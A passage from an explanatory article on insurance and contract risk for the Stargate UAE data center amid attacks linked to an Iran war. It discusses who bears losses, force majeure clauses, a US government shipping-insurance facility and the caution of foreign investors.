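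The owner of the damaged property is the first to bear any loss that insurance doesn't cover. At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns both the buildings and the chips, so the loss would in effect fall on the Emirati state. G42's contracts could shift some of it. A force majeure clause excuses a party that can't perform because of an event outside its control, and negotiators in the region are now examining these clauses closely, according to Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals*. Depending on the wording, a tenant might be able to stop paying rent while the site was down, or might have to keep paying for computers it couldn't use. After nine months of attacks, a company can hardly call another one unforeseeable, so a contract signed now should specify who bears the loss.

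Governments sometimes provide cover when private insurers won't. In March the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender and insurer, announced a $20 billion facility for ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026). There seems to be no equivalent for data centers. A facility of the same size would cover only about half of Stargate UAE, and American taxpayers would be insuring property owned mostly by an Emirati company.

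The UAE is rich enough to insure itself, which is one reason it can keep building. Foreign investors and lenders are less able to absorb such a large loss. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds could build the data halls and supply the power, but that the projects risked having no servers unless Western cloud companies made long-term commitments.
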